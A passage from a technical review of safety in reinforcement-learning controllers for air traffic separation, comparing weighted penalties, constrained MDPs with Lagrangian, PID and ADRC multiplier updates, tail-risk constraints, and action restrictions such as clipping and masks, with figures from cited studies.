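One penalty keeps each aircraft near the centreline of its route. With $d_c$ as the distance from it in nautical miles,

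$$r_c=e^{-(d_c/6)^2}-1$$

An aircraft 1 mile off the airway's centerline loses 0.03 points a step, one 5 miles off loses 0.5, and one at the edge of the airway, 10 miles off, loses 0.94. Small deviations are barely penalized, which matches how air traffic controllers treat them.

A second penalty, which the study calls action damping, discourages frequent instructions. If $n$ is the number of six-second steps since the last instruction, it is

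$$r_a=\frac{n}{10}-1\quad\text{for } n<10$$

and zero after that. If the count restarts at zero with each instruction, one instruction costs 1 + 0.9 + … + 0.1 = 5.5 points over the following minute. Seven instructions a minute apart would cost 38.5 points, but seven in consecutive steps cost only 11.5. A policy that has to turn an aircraft by 70 degrees therefore does best to issue seven 10-degree turns in a row.

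The safety penalty depends on the present distance $d_{1,2}$ between the aircraft and on $d_s$, the smallest distance predicted if neither receives another instruction:

$$r_s=\left(\frac{d_{1,2}}{150}-1\right)e^{-(d_s/5)^2}\quad\text{for } d_{1,2}<150$$

Carvell and colleagues criticise earlier work for penalising only losses of separation, which lets a policy rely on last-moment corrections. Their penalty starts long before a breach. Two aircraft that begin 120 miles apart on a collision course, each flying at 480 knots and never turning, lose about 90 points on the way, including the penalty's weight of 2. But the penalty varies smoothly with the predicted gap, so it does not jump at the legal minimum. Before scaling for present distance, a predicted gap of 4.9 miles gives a penalty of 0.38 and one of 5.1 miles gives 0.35, although only the first breaks the rule.

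At the end of a run, the policy also earns 5 points each for leaving by the right exit, staying inside the sector and issuing fewer than 30 instructions per aircraft, plus 20 more if it does all three. The researchers set the weights (1 for the centreline, 0.3 for damping and 2 for safety in the avoidance task) by trying many combinations and checking how often the policy met these three criteria, which did not include keeping the aircraft separated.

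Action-stacking happens after training. The software queries the policy for an action, updates only the aircraft's assigned heading, and queries the policy again without first advancing the simulation by six seconds. It adds up identical 10-degree turns until the policy selects no action or an action for the other aircraft. Seven right turns, for example, then reach the pilot as one clearance to turn right 70 degrees.

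In navigation without a safety penalty, the undamped policy issued an average of 113 instructions per run, many of them alternating between left and right. The damping penalty cut the average to 14.5, and stacking halved it to 7.2. The penalty accounted for most of the reduction, and stacking also depends on it, because alternating turns cannot be merged. For comparison, the researchers trained a policy that could choose turns of up to 90 degrees directly, from 37 possible actions. It needed 6.3 instructions, which they say is not a statistically significant difference from 7.2.

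Avoidance was much harder. After 30 million further training steps, or about 60 hours, the stacked policy lost separation in 1 of 100 test runs and the 37-action policy in 9. The 37-action policy might catch up with more training, and 100 runs leave wide uncertainty about the true rates. The stacked policy also issued an average of 81.2 instructions per run, or about 41 per aircraft, so most runs must have broken the study's limit of fewer than 30. The study's example of avoidance, a run that took 7 instructions and kept the aircraft 18 miles apart, is far from typical. With the safety penalty added to the others, the policy kept the aircraft apart in nearly every run but no longer kept the number of instructions low.

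### Why researchers keep using penalties

In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) first write the separation minimum and the sector boundary as constraints that must always hold. For training, they turn both into penalties so that the policy can break the rules early on and learn from a wider range of situations. They keep strict limits only on what the aircraft can physically do and on which flight levels it may use.

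Penalties can also apply before a safety limit is broken. If the only penalty is for a collision, a new policy learns nothing about safety until it collides. Aziz and Wei therefore subtract points when a loss of separation is predicted, and subtract more as the predicted loss gets closer in time. Once separation is lost, a further penalty grows as the distance shrinks, and a near mid-air collision subtracts 100 points. In a study of air-taxi traffic, *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, Murthy, Gao and colleagues (2025) found that a policy learned quickly to fly quietly but took longer to learn to keep aircraft apart, because noise affects the reward at every step, while the separation penalty appears only when other aircraft are near.

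Many operating rules are also preferences, with no point at which something becomes forbidden. Controllers prefer few instructions and short routes, but no fixed number of miles makes a detour unacceptable. A weighted sum handles such preferences easily. *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Sharifi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) combines five terms in the reward for delivery drones over a suburb of Dallas. The penalty is 1 point for a near collision, at less than 100 metres, and up to 0.1 for a distance between 100 and 500 metres. Each step of speeding up or slowing down subtracts 0.0001, so 10,000 of them add up to the same penalty as one near collision.

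Other recent papers use similar sums. *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors* (2026) adds a conflict penalty to rewards for following an air corridor and reaching the goal. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance under GPS Degradation* (2026), the reward penalises closeness and control effort. The simulator calculates the reward from the drones' true positions, although the policy sees only corrupted ones. It can do this because the penalty is used only during training.

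### Higher scores with more breaches

If the reward is a sum of terms, a policy can increase its total while becoming less safe, and this has happened in several studies. Li and colleagues compared PPO with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise and can keep several manoeuvres available for the same conflict. PPO ended training with a slightly higher reward. But in 1,000 test runs among 48 other aircraft, PPO lost separation in 10.7% of runs and had a near collision in 6.4%, compared with 2.8% and 1.2% for the diffusion policy. Both policies reached their waypoint in about 94% of runs.

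The sizes of the terms help to explain this. In those tests, PPO lost an average of 98 points per run on progress to the waypoint, mostly through a penalty for distance, and only about 2 points on safety, so even a large difference in safety barely changes the total. The weights can also favor unsafe flight. A near collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, which stops the distance penalty too. That penalty averaged about 0.3 points a step, and reaching the waypoint adds only 1 point. An aircraft more than about six average steps from its waypoint would therefore score better by having a near collision at once than by completing the flight. The trained policies did not do this, but a more thorough search for the highest reward might produce one that does.

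Sharifi and colleagues had two companies' drone fleets share airspace. When both fleets used learned policies, there were 0.22 near collisions per run, compared with 0.77 when both followed fixed rules, but flights were 23% to 25% longer. When one fleet used a learned policy and the other followed the rules, near collisions fell to 0.006 per run, yet the average reward was lower than with two learned policies. Choosing between these two arrangements by average reward would therefore favor two learned policies, despite more than 30 times as many near collisions.

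Aziz and Wei saw a milder version of this problem when they compared neural networks of different depths. The deepest network kept aircraft within 10 knots of their desired speed 72% of the time, against 69.8% for the shallowest, but it had 0.037 near collisions per run against 0.002. They suggest that the deeper network may have learned mainly to earn the speed reward, which was available whenever no conflict was in sight. It may also have needed more training, since all the networks received the same number of updates.

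### Finding the right weight

Murthy and colleagues measured how a policy's behavior changes with the weights in its reward. Their policy assigns 136 aircraft over South Austin to five levels between 1,000 and 3,000 feet. Flying higher reduces noise on the ground, but putting every aircraft at the top level increases conflicts. They trained a separate policy for each of ten weightings, from 100% separation to 55% separation and 45% noise. With moderate weight on noise, aircraft climbed to the top level, descended to avoid one another and climbed back. Once the weight on separation fell to 80% or less, they stayed at the top even during persistent conflicts, and losses of separation rose. The researchers found this threshold only by training policies on both sides of it, because it can't be read from the reward formula.

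Putting more weight on safety did not eliminate losses of separation. A policy that Murthy and colleagues trained on separation alone still averaged about one loss per scenario across 20 randomly varied traffic scenarios. A policy with 5% of the weight on noise averaged 4.3 in the same scenarios, although the two may not have trained on the same traffic. A simple rule that gives each stream of traffic its turn at an intersection while the others wait outside had no losses, because it prevents them by construction. Under this rule, the average trip took 635 seconds instead of 585, and aircraft spent an average of 93 seconds halted in mid-air, which uses a lot of energy.

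A very large weight can instead teach a policy to do nothing. Suppose that completing a flight earns 1 point, a loss of separation subtracts 100, and staying on the ground earns nothing. Early in training, when the policy loses separation on one flight in 20, flying averages minus 4 points, so the policy learns to stay on the ground. If it could get down to one loss in 1,000 flights, flying would average 0.9 points. Halving that rate would add only 0.05 points, so the best policy would not take a detour that reduced its reward by more than that. At that stage, the weight that was too large early in training may be too small.

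*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) describes this problem for cars. It calculates how many kilometres a car must drive per collision before published reward functions favour driving over not driving, and compares these figures with those of groups such as drunk drivers and 16- to 17-year-olds. It suggests starting with a small collision weight and raising it to its true value as the policy improves. Aircraft that can hover can also avoid penalties by stopping. Aziz and Wei had to remove aircraft from their simulation once they were more than 20 minutes late, because they might otherwise stop in mid-air and the simulation would never end.

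A weight that works in training can fail when the traffic changes. An aircraft in a busier sector meets more conflicts, but the penalty for a minute's delay stays the same, so the designer's balance between the two no longer holds. Aziz and Wei warn that a policy trained in moderate traffic may become unsafe in dense traffic and too cautious in light traffic. In tests by Li and colleagues, where the densest stage of training had only 36 aircraft, PPO lost separation in 0.7% of runs among 24 other aircraft, 8% among 36 and 10.7% among 48.

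Training on more varied traffic helps a controller handle unfamiliar scenarios. When Murthy and colleagues trained on a single scenario, losses of separation rose from 0.68 in that scenario to 0.94 in unfamiliar ones. With ten or more training scenarios the gap disappeared, but breaches still occurred. A designer who knows the acceptable rate of breaches cannot enter it in a weighted sum. The designer has to guess a penalty weight, train, count the breaches and try again, unless the training method accepts the rate as a limit and adjusts the weight automatically.

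## Rules as limits on expected cost

In a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer writes a reward $R$ for the task and a separate cost $C$ for each rule, such as 1 for every loss of separation and 0 otherwise. Each cost has a limit $d$. If $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total reward of a policy and $J_C(\pi)$ its expected total cost, training has to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

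A traffic controller might be limited to 0.01 losses of separation per episode (one simulated run) and 20 instructions per aircraft.

Many studies discount costs as they do rewards, which can give late breaches too little weight. In a run of 300 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, a loss of separation at the last step counts only about 5% as much as one at the first step. If every run has a fixed length, researchers can add up the costs without discounting, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) did in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*.

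When a problem has a finite number of states and the designer knows every transition probability, linear programming finds the best policy. Aircraft control has far too many states for that, so the controller has to learn a good policy by trial and error.

### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

The most common approach turns the limit back into a penalty, but lets the weight change during training. It uses the Lagrangian, a function of both the policy and the weight $\lambda\ge 0$:

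$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

For any one policy, the lowest value of $L$ over $\lambda$ depends on whether the policy meets the limit. If it does, the bracket is zero or negative, so the lowest value is $J_R(\pi)$, at $\lambda=0$. If it doesn't, $L$ falls without bound as $\lambda$ grows. Choosing the policy that maximizes this lowest value therefore solves the original problem of earning the most reward while meeting the limit.

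Training alternates between the policy and the weight. While $\lambda$ stays fixed, $\lambda d$ is the same for every policy, so PPO or any other standard method can improve the policy using the reward $R-\lambda C$. While the policy stays fixed, raising $\lambda$ lowers $L$ whenever the cost is above the limit. This gives the update

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The weight $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier. Training raises it while the policy breaks the limit and lowers it while the policy stays below the limit.

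Suppose the limit is 0.01 losses of separation per episode, $\eta$ is 500, and the multiplier $\lambda$ starts at zero with a policy that averages 0.05 losses per episode. Suppose also that the loss rate stays the same when $\lambda$ is 20, falls by 0.0005 in the next round for each point $\lambda$ is above 20, and rises by the same amount for each point below.

| Round | Losses per episode | Multiplier after the update |
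|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 0.050 | 40.0 |
| 3 | 0.040 | 55.0 |
| 4 | 0.023 | 61.3 |
| 5 | 0.002 | 57.2 |
| 6 | 0 | 52.2 |
| 13 | 0 | 17.2 |
| 17 | 0.015 | 12.6 |
| 19 | 0.020 | 21.7 |

By round 6 the losses have stopped, but the multiplier is still 52. It can fall by at most $\eta d$, or 5 points a round, so it stays above 20 until round 13. Until then the policy keeps aircraft further apart than the limit requires and delays them needlessly. Losses then return, pass the limit in round 17 and peak at twice the limit in round 19.

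The example assumes that training can measure the loss rate exactly. With 100 episodes per round and a true rate of 0.01, about 37% of rounds would contain no loss, and the multiplier would fall in those rounds even though the policy was exactly at its limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

A multiplier method is designed to meet the limit by the end of training, but the policy may break it often along the way. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduces a method, CPO, that is designed to keep every intermediate policy near the limit. Each update has four steps.

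1. Run the current policy, with parameters $\theta_k$, for a batch of episodes. From these, estimate $g$, the direction in which the reward rises fastest, and $b$, the same for the cost. Also estimate the excess cost $c=J_C-d$, and a matrix $H$ that measures how much a change in the parameters alters the policy's action probabilities.
2. Look for the change $\Delta$ in the parameters that solves

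$$\max_{\Delta}\ g^{T}\Delta\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{T}\Delta\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,\Delta^{T}H\Delta\le\delta$$

3. If no change satisfies both conditions, ignore the reward and take the largest permitted step that lowers the cost.
4. Check the step against the batch, and shorten it until the estimated cost meets the limit.

If the current policy averages 0.008 losses and the limit is 0.01, the second step may raise the estimated cost by up to 0.002 to increase reward. If the policy averages 0.05 and no permitted change can remove the excess of 0.04, the third step lowers the cost first, even if reward falls.

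The condition with $\delta$ defines a trust region, a neighbourhood of the current policy in which the estimates are reliable. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that CPO's estimates use only data from the current policy. The estimated reward has the correct value and slope at that policy, but it can become inaccurate as the policy changes.

For the exact version of the update, Achiam and colleagues prove a bound on how far one step can overshoot:

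$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\le d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected future cost, from any state, when the new policy chooses one action and the old policy continues. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the bound multiplies $\epsilon$ by about 1,400, so it guarantees an overshoot of no more than 0.01 losses only if $\epsilon$ is below about 0.000007. The bound therefore guarantees very little for rare, serious breaches, and the evidence for CPO's practical value comes from experiments.

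In those experiments, simulated robots earned reward for running in a wide circle or collecting apples, and incurred a cost for leaving a safe area or touching bombs. CPO kept the cost close to the limit in all the tasks. A multiplier method usually met the limit by the end, but in one task its cost spiked when a four-legged robot learned to run, because running required a higher multiplier than the robot's earlier behavior. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented breaches in the simplest tasks, but could greatly reduce the reward.

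Achiam and colleagues also added to the cost a predicted probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which almost eliminated the remaining breaches. The equivalent in air traffic control would be to penalize conflicts as well as losses of separation. But CPO is slower and more complicated than a multiplier method. Stooke and colleagues cite a later comparison on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks, in which simple multiplier methods did as well as CPO or better.

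### Why the multiplier oscillates

Engineers know the behaviour in the table from thermostats and autopilots. The multiplier is a running sum of past excesses, a method known as integral control. The sum grows while the cost is above the limit, so it peaks just as the cost reaches the limit and then takes time to shrink. Stooke and colleagues observed oscillation or overshoot in most of the Safety Gym tasks they tried.

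A larger step size damped the swings in their experiments, but it also reduced the reward, because noisy cost estimates then threw the multiplier from one extreme to the other. They instead added two terms from PID control, the standard method in industrial controllers. If $e_k=J_C-d$ is the present excess and $I_k$ the running sum of excesses, which never falls below zero, the multiplier becomes

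$$\lambda_k=\max\big(0,\ K_I I_k+K_P e_k+K_D\max(0,\ J_{C,k}-J_{C,k-1})\big)$$

The proportional term, with weight $K_P$, depends on how far the cost currently exceeds the limit and drops to zero as soon as the excess does. The derivative term, with weight $K_D$, takes effect when the cost is rising, even if the cost is still below the limit.

In the example above, setting $K_I=500$, $K_P=1{,}000$ and $K_D=0$ prevents most of the oscillation. The loss rate falls below the limit in round 4, reaches its lowest point of 0.003 in round 5, and rises to a peak of only 0.0108 in round 12 before settling. In Stooke and colleagues' experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, the proportional term also removed most of the oscillation while keeping the reward high, and the derivative term prevented the initial overshoot.

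PID control has three weights to tune, and good values for one task may fail in another. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, use active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two changes. First, the multiplier tracks a moving target that starts at the present cost and shrinks smoothly to the limit. If the cost starts at $x_0$ and is steady, the target after $t$ rounds is

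$$r(t)=d+(x_0-d)(1+c_r t)\,e^{-c_r t}$$

With a starting cost of 0.05, a limit of 0.01 and a tightening speed $c_r$ of 0.1, the target would be 0.026 after 20 rounds and 0.012 after 50. Second, an observer, a small running calculation, estimates how much of the change in cost comes from influences outside the multiplier's control, such as noise or a newly learned skill, and the update compensates for that amount.

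Zhang and colleagues combined the three kinds of multiplier with four common training methods on two simulated driving tasks. These are the percentages of training in which the cost was above its limit:

| Training method | CarPush: classical / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: classical / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68 / 62 / 42 | 81 / 72 / 47 |
| TRPO | 55 / 45 / 29 | 64 / 49 / 34 |
| DDPG | 66 / 52 / 47 | 71 / 72 / 68 |
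| TD3 | 81 / 70 / 41 | 75 / 73 / 71 |

ADRC has the lowest figure in every row, but its lead over PID for DDPG and TD3 in RacecarGoal is smaller than the variation between runs. Even in the best case, the policy was over its limit for 29% of training. This is partly deliberate, because the moving target allows breaches early on. When Zhang and colleagues removed the moving target from the PPO version, the figure in one RacecarGoal comparison rose from 33% to 65%, compared with 79% for PID.

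Breaches during simulated training harm nobody, so breaches by the finished policy matter more. In a swimming task, the final policies trained with ADRC broke the limit 14% of the time with PPO and 12% with TRPO, compared with 28% and 38% for those trained with PID. These are large improvements, but a learned air traffic controller that exceeded its limit that often would be unusable.

### The case for constraints over penalties

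One argument for constraints is that aviation regulators and operators set limits, such as a minimum distance or a maximum number of instructions, but don't publish how many minutes of delay one loss of separation is worth. A designer can specify a CMDP from the limits alone, but would need that number to set a fixed penalty.

Designers also cannot easily work out the right penalty weight from the cost limit. Achiam and colleagues trained the four-legged robot with fixed penalties. With a weight of 1 it incurred very high costs, and with a weight of 5 it never learned to earn any reward. The right weight also depends on how rewards are scaled. Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying all rewards by 10 leaves the best policy unchanged but makes the required weight 10 times larger.

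The remaining premise is that training can find the penalty weight by itself. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, tested this with a wheeled robot that had to reach a target while obeying rules about turning. With a fixed penalty of 0.1 per breach, the robot navigated well but often broke the rules. Raising the penalty to 1 made breaches rare but navigation poor. With their multiplier method, the robot navigated as well as it did under the smaller penalty and broke the rules as rarely as it did under the larger one. If all three premises hold, a designer who knows the acceptable breach rate can skip the search over penalty weights.

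This last premise is the weakest of the three. Multiplier methods also have settings to choose, and the results of Zhang and colleagues show how often the cost can stay above its limit. But a poor step size mainly affects how quickly and smoothly training reaches the limit, while a poor penalty weight changes the final policy.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy keeps the cost strictly below its limit (Slater's condition), there is a fixed penalty weight for which the best penalised score equals the best score under the constraint. Constraints and penalties then offer the same trade-offs between reward and cost, which seems to undercut the case for using constraints instead of penalties.

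The proof describes each policy by the discounted share of time it spends in each combination of state and action. Expected reward and expected cost are both weighted sums of these shares. For any two policies, there is a third whose shares are the average of theirs, so its expected reward and cost are also the averages of theirs. This makes the curve of best attainable reward against the cost limit concave, so a straight line can touch it at the chosen limit without crossing it. The slope of that line is the weight. Neural networks cannot represent every policy, but Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting error is small if the network can approximate any policy closely.

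So constraints do not, in general, make better trade-offs possible. One argument for them is that a designer can know a suitable weight exists without knowing its value. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) note in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the right weight depends on the transition probabilities, which are unknown. In air traffic control, those probabilities change with the traffic, so each change of sector or season could require a search for a new weight. With a CMDP, the designer can keep the same limit and retrain the controller.

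A CMDP doesn't adapt by itself after training, however, and its limit applies to the average over the training traffic. Suppose 90% of training episodes have light traffic and average 0.002 losses each, while the other 10% have dense traffic and average 0.08. The overall average is 0.0098, so the policy meets a limit of 0.01 even though its average in dense traffic is eight times that limit. A designer who wants the limit to hold in both kinds of traffic needs a separate constraint for each.

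The other reply is that the right weight may not determine the right policy. Suppose a bold policy causes 0.03 losses per flight and no delay, a cautious one causes no losses and 3 minutes of delay, and the only other options are mixtures of the two. With a limit of 0.01 losses per flight, the best solution is to use the bold policy on a third of flights and the cautious one on the rest, for an average delay of 2 minutes. The matching weight is 100 minutes per loss. At that weight, both policies and every mixture of them score minus 3, so training could return any of them. At 99 it returns the bold policy, and at 101 the cautious one.

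Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example of this. An agent has to spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and as much of the rest as possible in a space between them. It must cross that space to change regions and cannot stay there for more than one step at a time. Let a step in the space earn 1 point and a step in either region earn $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the best policy stays in one region and spends too little time in the other. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the agent returns to the space every second step, which leaves only half its time for the two regions, which together require two-thirds. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every policy earns the same.

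The multiplier update has the same difficulty, because it also relies on weighted rewards. As the multiplier changes, the agent switches between policies. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, under conditions similar to those of Paternain and colleagues, the agent's behaviour meets every limit in the long run and comes close to the best possible reward. But the policy from the round where training stops may not meet the limits. They therefore give the policy the multiplier as an extra input and keep updating the multiplier in operation.

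For separation, that solution is hard to accept. A multiplier that responds to real losses of separation would make the controller more cautious only after a loss, and less cautious after a long period without one. A regulator is also unlikely to approve a mixture that deliberately flies every third aircraft by the bold policy. For softer rules, such as a budget for instructions, either approach would be reasonable. The problem is also smaller if policies exist at every intermediate level of caution, because the right weight can then select one.

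The duality result can fail when the designer knows only a range for the transition probabilities and the limit has to hold in the worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example in which the equivalence with a fixed weight holds only when the range shrinks to a single value. A designer who wants a limit to hold for every plausible wind and climb rate faces this kind of problem.

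### A limit of zero

For a loss of separation or a collision, the natural limit on expected cost seems to be zero. Since the cost is never negative, meeting this limit means the breach has no chance of happening. But no policy can have an expected cost strictly below the limit, so Slater's condition fails and the guarantee of Paternain and colleagues no longer applies.

The multiplier update also fails when $d=0$, because it becomes $\lambda\leftarrow\lambda+\eta J_C$ and $\lambda$ can never decrease. Every breach in training, including those caused by early exploration or a gust, raises $\lambda$ permanently. The policy may then avoid any manoeuvre that carries a risk, as it can with a very large fixed penalty. If no breaches occur, $\lambda$ stops changing, whether the policy is perfectly safe or hasn't yet encountered the traffic in which it fails.

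Corsi and colleagues consider it "almost impossible" to train a policy with a true cost of zero, and treat the limit as an allowed amount of unwanted behaviour. A designer can choose a small positive limit, but a smaller limit requires more episodes per update to measure the cost. If even one breach is unacceptable, blocking the actions that lead to it is more direct than assigning them a cost.

### What an average hides

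Two policies can each lose separation in 1% of flights but fail in different ways. One fails at random, regardless of the situation. The other fails only in one geometry, such as a fast aircraft overtaking a slower one in a climb, but it fails every time that geometry occurs, which is in 1% of flights. Both have an expected cost of 0.01, so they meet the same limit.

On a day when weather or a route closure puts 20% of flights into the difficult geometry, the second policy loses separation in 20% of flights, while the first stays at 1%. However, engineers can find the second policy's weakness, reproduce it and hand such cases to a human, which they can't do with the first policy's failures because those follow no pattern.

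A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode contains any breach at all:

$$P(\text{at least one breach})\le\delta$$

A chance constraint differs from a limit on the expected number of breaches when several breaches can occur in the same flight. One flight with ten losses of separation has the same total as ten flights with one loss each, but it counts as one failed flight instead of ten. A chance constraint does not distinguish the two policies above, since both fail in 1% of flights.

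Tail-risk constraints limit how bad the worst outcomes are. The usual measure is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\min_{\nu}\Big\{\nu+\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\,C-\nu)\big]\Big\}$$

Suppose the cost is the number of miles by which an aircraft comes inside the 5-mile minimum. If one policy lets aircraft come within 4.5 miles of each other in 1% of flights and another lets them come within 0.5 miles equally often, both breach the minimum at the same rate. But the average intrusion in the worst 1% of flights is 0.5 miles for the first policy and 4.5 miles for the second, so a 1-mile limit on this average (the CVaR) rules out only the second. *TRC* (2023) builds this kind of constraint into a trust-region method related to CPO. The drawback is that training has few episodes from which to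 learn about the tail, only 10 in every 1,000 when $\alpha=0.01$.

CVaR over all flights would still not distinguish the random policy from the one with a blind spot if their breaches were equally severe. To tell them apart, the designer has to set a separate limit for each geometry, because in the blind-spot geometry the random policy breaches on 1% of flights and the other policy on 100%. This works only for geometries that somebody has listed.

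### Aviation examples

The most direct test in aviation is a study of helicopter refuelling. A tanker aircraft trails a hose ending in a basket, called a drogue, and the helicopter has to fly a probe into it through disturbed air. In *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra (2023) let a learned policy correct the commands of a conventional controller for a simulated Black Hawk. The policy had little authority at first and more as the probe approached the drogue. The safety rule required a probability of at least 99% that the helicopter would not overshoot the drogue over 70 steps, or 7 seconds.

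They turned this chance constraint into a limit on an expected total, which a multiplier method could handle. With a discount factor of 0.98, a helicopter that never breaks the rule has a discounted total of 50 safe steps. An unsafe step in the first 70 reduces the total by at least $0.98^{70}$, or about 0.24. If the expected total is within $0.01\times0.24$ of 50, the probability of an unsafe step in the first 70 is therefore at most 1%. The limit is stricter than necessary, because an early breach reduces the total by more than 0.24.

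Training used a simplified helicopter model that responds instantly to attitude commands. In 100 simulated dockings with that model, the policy missed the centre of the drogue by an average of 7 cm and never broke the safety rule. On the full-scale model, without further training, it overshot the drogue and broke the rule. Jayarathne and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear effects that the simplified model leaves out. The multiplier had settled at 0.135 for the simplified model, and the method does not guarantee that this weight suits the full-scale model.

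The docking errors on the full-scale model also show that a low mean error does not rule out large individual errors. The constrained policy had a mean error of 31 cm, slightly better than the conventional controller's 32 cm, but its largest error in 100 runs was 1.14 m, compared with 0.55 m for the conventional controller. A policy trained without the safety constraint had a lower mean error, 25 cm, but a larger maximum, 1.33 m.

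Few studies apply CMDPs to traffic separation, although Ghosh and colleagues suggested constrained learning for air traffic control in 2020. Most recent work uses an ordinary reward. *AAM-Gym* (2022), a testbed for air-taxi traffic, penalises aircraft as they approach the separation threshold. *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (2023) models the task as an MDP with a single reward function, and Aziz and Wei also combine safety and speed in one reward. There is therefore little direct evidence on whether cost limits would keep aircraft apart better than penalties do.

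Industrial scheduling is a rough substitute, since its rules resemble business rules in aviation. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) provides nine such tasks. In one, a policy switches power stations on and off and must leave each in its new state for a minimum time, much as a traffic controller must wait between instructions. The simulator corrects a forbidden command and adds a cost for it. The paper tests CPO, two multiplier methods and two other constrained methods. It reports that some tasks were manageable, but others exposed "fundamental limitations" of current algorithms.

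### Turning expert rules into costs

A CMDP needs a program that detects each breach as it happens. A minimum distance can be checked in one line of code, but rules about sequences are harder to write and check. Corsi and colleagues use scenario-based programming, in which an expert writes each rule as a small separate program called a scenario. Scenarios run side by side, and at each step a scenario can request, wait for or block an event, so an expert can add a rule without rewriting the others.

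Their wheeled robot could move forward or turn 30 degrees left or right. Policies trained only to reach the target often wasted time on the way, so the researchers wrote three scenarios to prevent this. The first blocked a turn that immediately reversed the previous one. The second blocked a seventh consecutive turn in the same direction, which would take the robot past 180 degrees. The third blocked any turn when the target was straight ahead and the way was clear.

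During training, the robot could still take an action that a rule prohibited, but it incurred a cost of 1 under that rule. Each rule had its own limit and multiplier. Early in training, the multipliers tended to grow so fast that the robot stopped learning the task, so Corsi and colleagues capped their combined weight at half of the total. This stabilises learning, but it also caps the penalty for breaking a rule, even when enforcing that rule would take a larger one.

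An air traffic expert could write similar scenarios. One would block a second instruction to the same aircraft within 60 seconds of the first. Another would block a left turn soon after a right turn, a sequence that the undamped policy trained by Carvell and colleagues tended to produce. The policy's inputs would still have to include the relevant history, a difficulty that Corsi and colleagues leave to future work.

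With standard training, the robot reversed a turn about 13 times per episode, turned too far about 3 times and turned needlessly about 17 times. Training with all three rules almost eliminated these behaviours. Training with only the rule against reversals raised the share of runs that reached the target from about 87% to 95%.

Corsi and colleagues then used formal verification, which searches mathematically for any input that would make a network break a rule. They checked 60 networks trained in the standard way and 60 trained with the rules. All 60 standard networks could reverse a turn. Of those trained with the rules, 38 were proved never to do so, and the other 22 still did for at least one input. For needless turns, the verifier proved 34 of the 60 safe, found a violation in 9 and ran out of time or memory on 17. A policy can therefore have an average cost close to zero and still choose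 a forbidden action in some situations.

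## Rules as restrictions on the available actions

Twenty-two of the networks for Corsi and colleagues' robot could still break the rule against the reversing turn. None could have done so if software had removed that turn from the robot's available actions. Such restrictions come in four forms: clipping, action masks, safety layers and shields. All four can work during and after training, but they need different amounts of information and can enforce different rules.

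### Clipping

Clipping replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit itself. If the policy asks for a 50-degree turn and the limit is 30, the aircraft turns 30 degrees:

$$a=\min\big(a_{\max},\ \max(a_{\min},\ a_{\text{policy}})\big)$$

Clipping a command to its allowed range requires only the limits, plus the previous command if the rule restricts how fast a command may change. Clipping enforces rules about single commands exactly, but it can't enforce separation between aircraft, because whether a 30-degree turn is safe depends on where the other aircraft are.

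Aircraft manufacturers already use limits of this kind. In *Reinforcement-learning-inspired Autonomous Flight Envelope Protection*, Antonakis and Kraïem describe how engineers set boundaries for quantities such as angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air), load factor and bank angle, then tune limiters and filters to keep the aircraft inside them. This is slow and expensive, partly because these quantities describe the aircraft's state, which commands change only indirectly. In *Complex Aircraft Maneuvering using Reinforcement-Learning-Augmented Sliding Mode-Based Control* (2026), a learned controller has limits on how far and how fast the control surfaces move, and a conventional feedback controller corrects its errors. With this protection, even partly trained policies became reliable enough to use.

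### Action masks

An action mask suits a policy that chooses from a fixed list. Before each decision, software checks every action on the list and sets the probability of the forbidden ones to zero. It then scales up the others so that they add up to 1. If $m(a)$ is 1 for a permitted action and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probabilities are

$$\pi_m(a\mid s)=\frac{m(a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_b m(b)\,\pi(b\mid s)}$$

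Suppose an aircraft can keep its heading or turn 10 or 20 degrees either way, and another aircraft is about to cross its path. For each choice, a program predicts how close the two aircraft will come. The mask then removes the choices predicted to break the 5-mile rule.

| Heading change | Predicted minimum distance | Mask | Policy's probability | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
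| 20° left | 6.1 miles | 1 | 10% | 25% |
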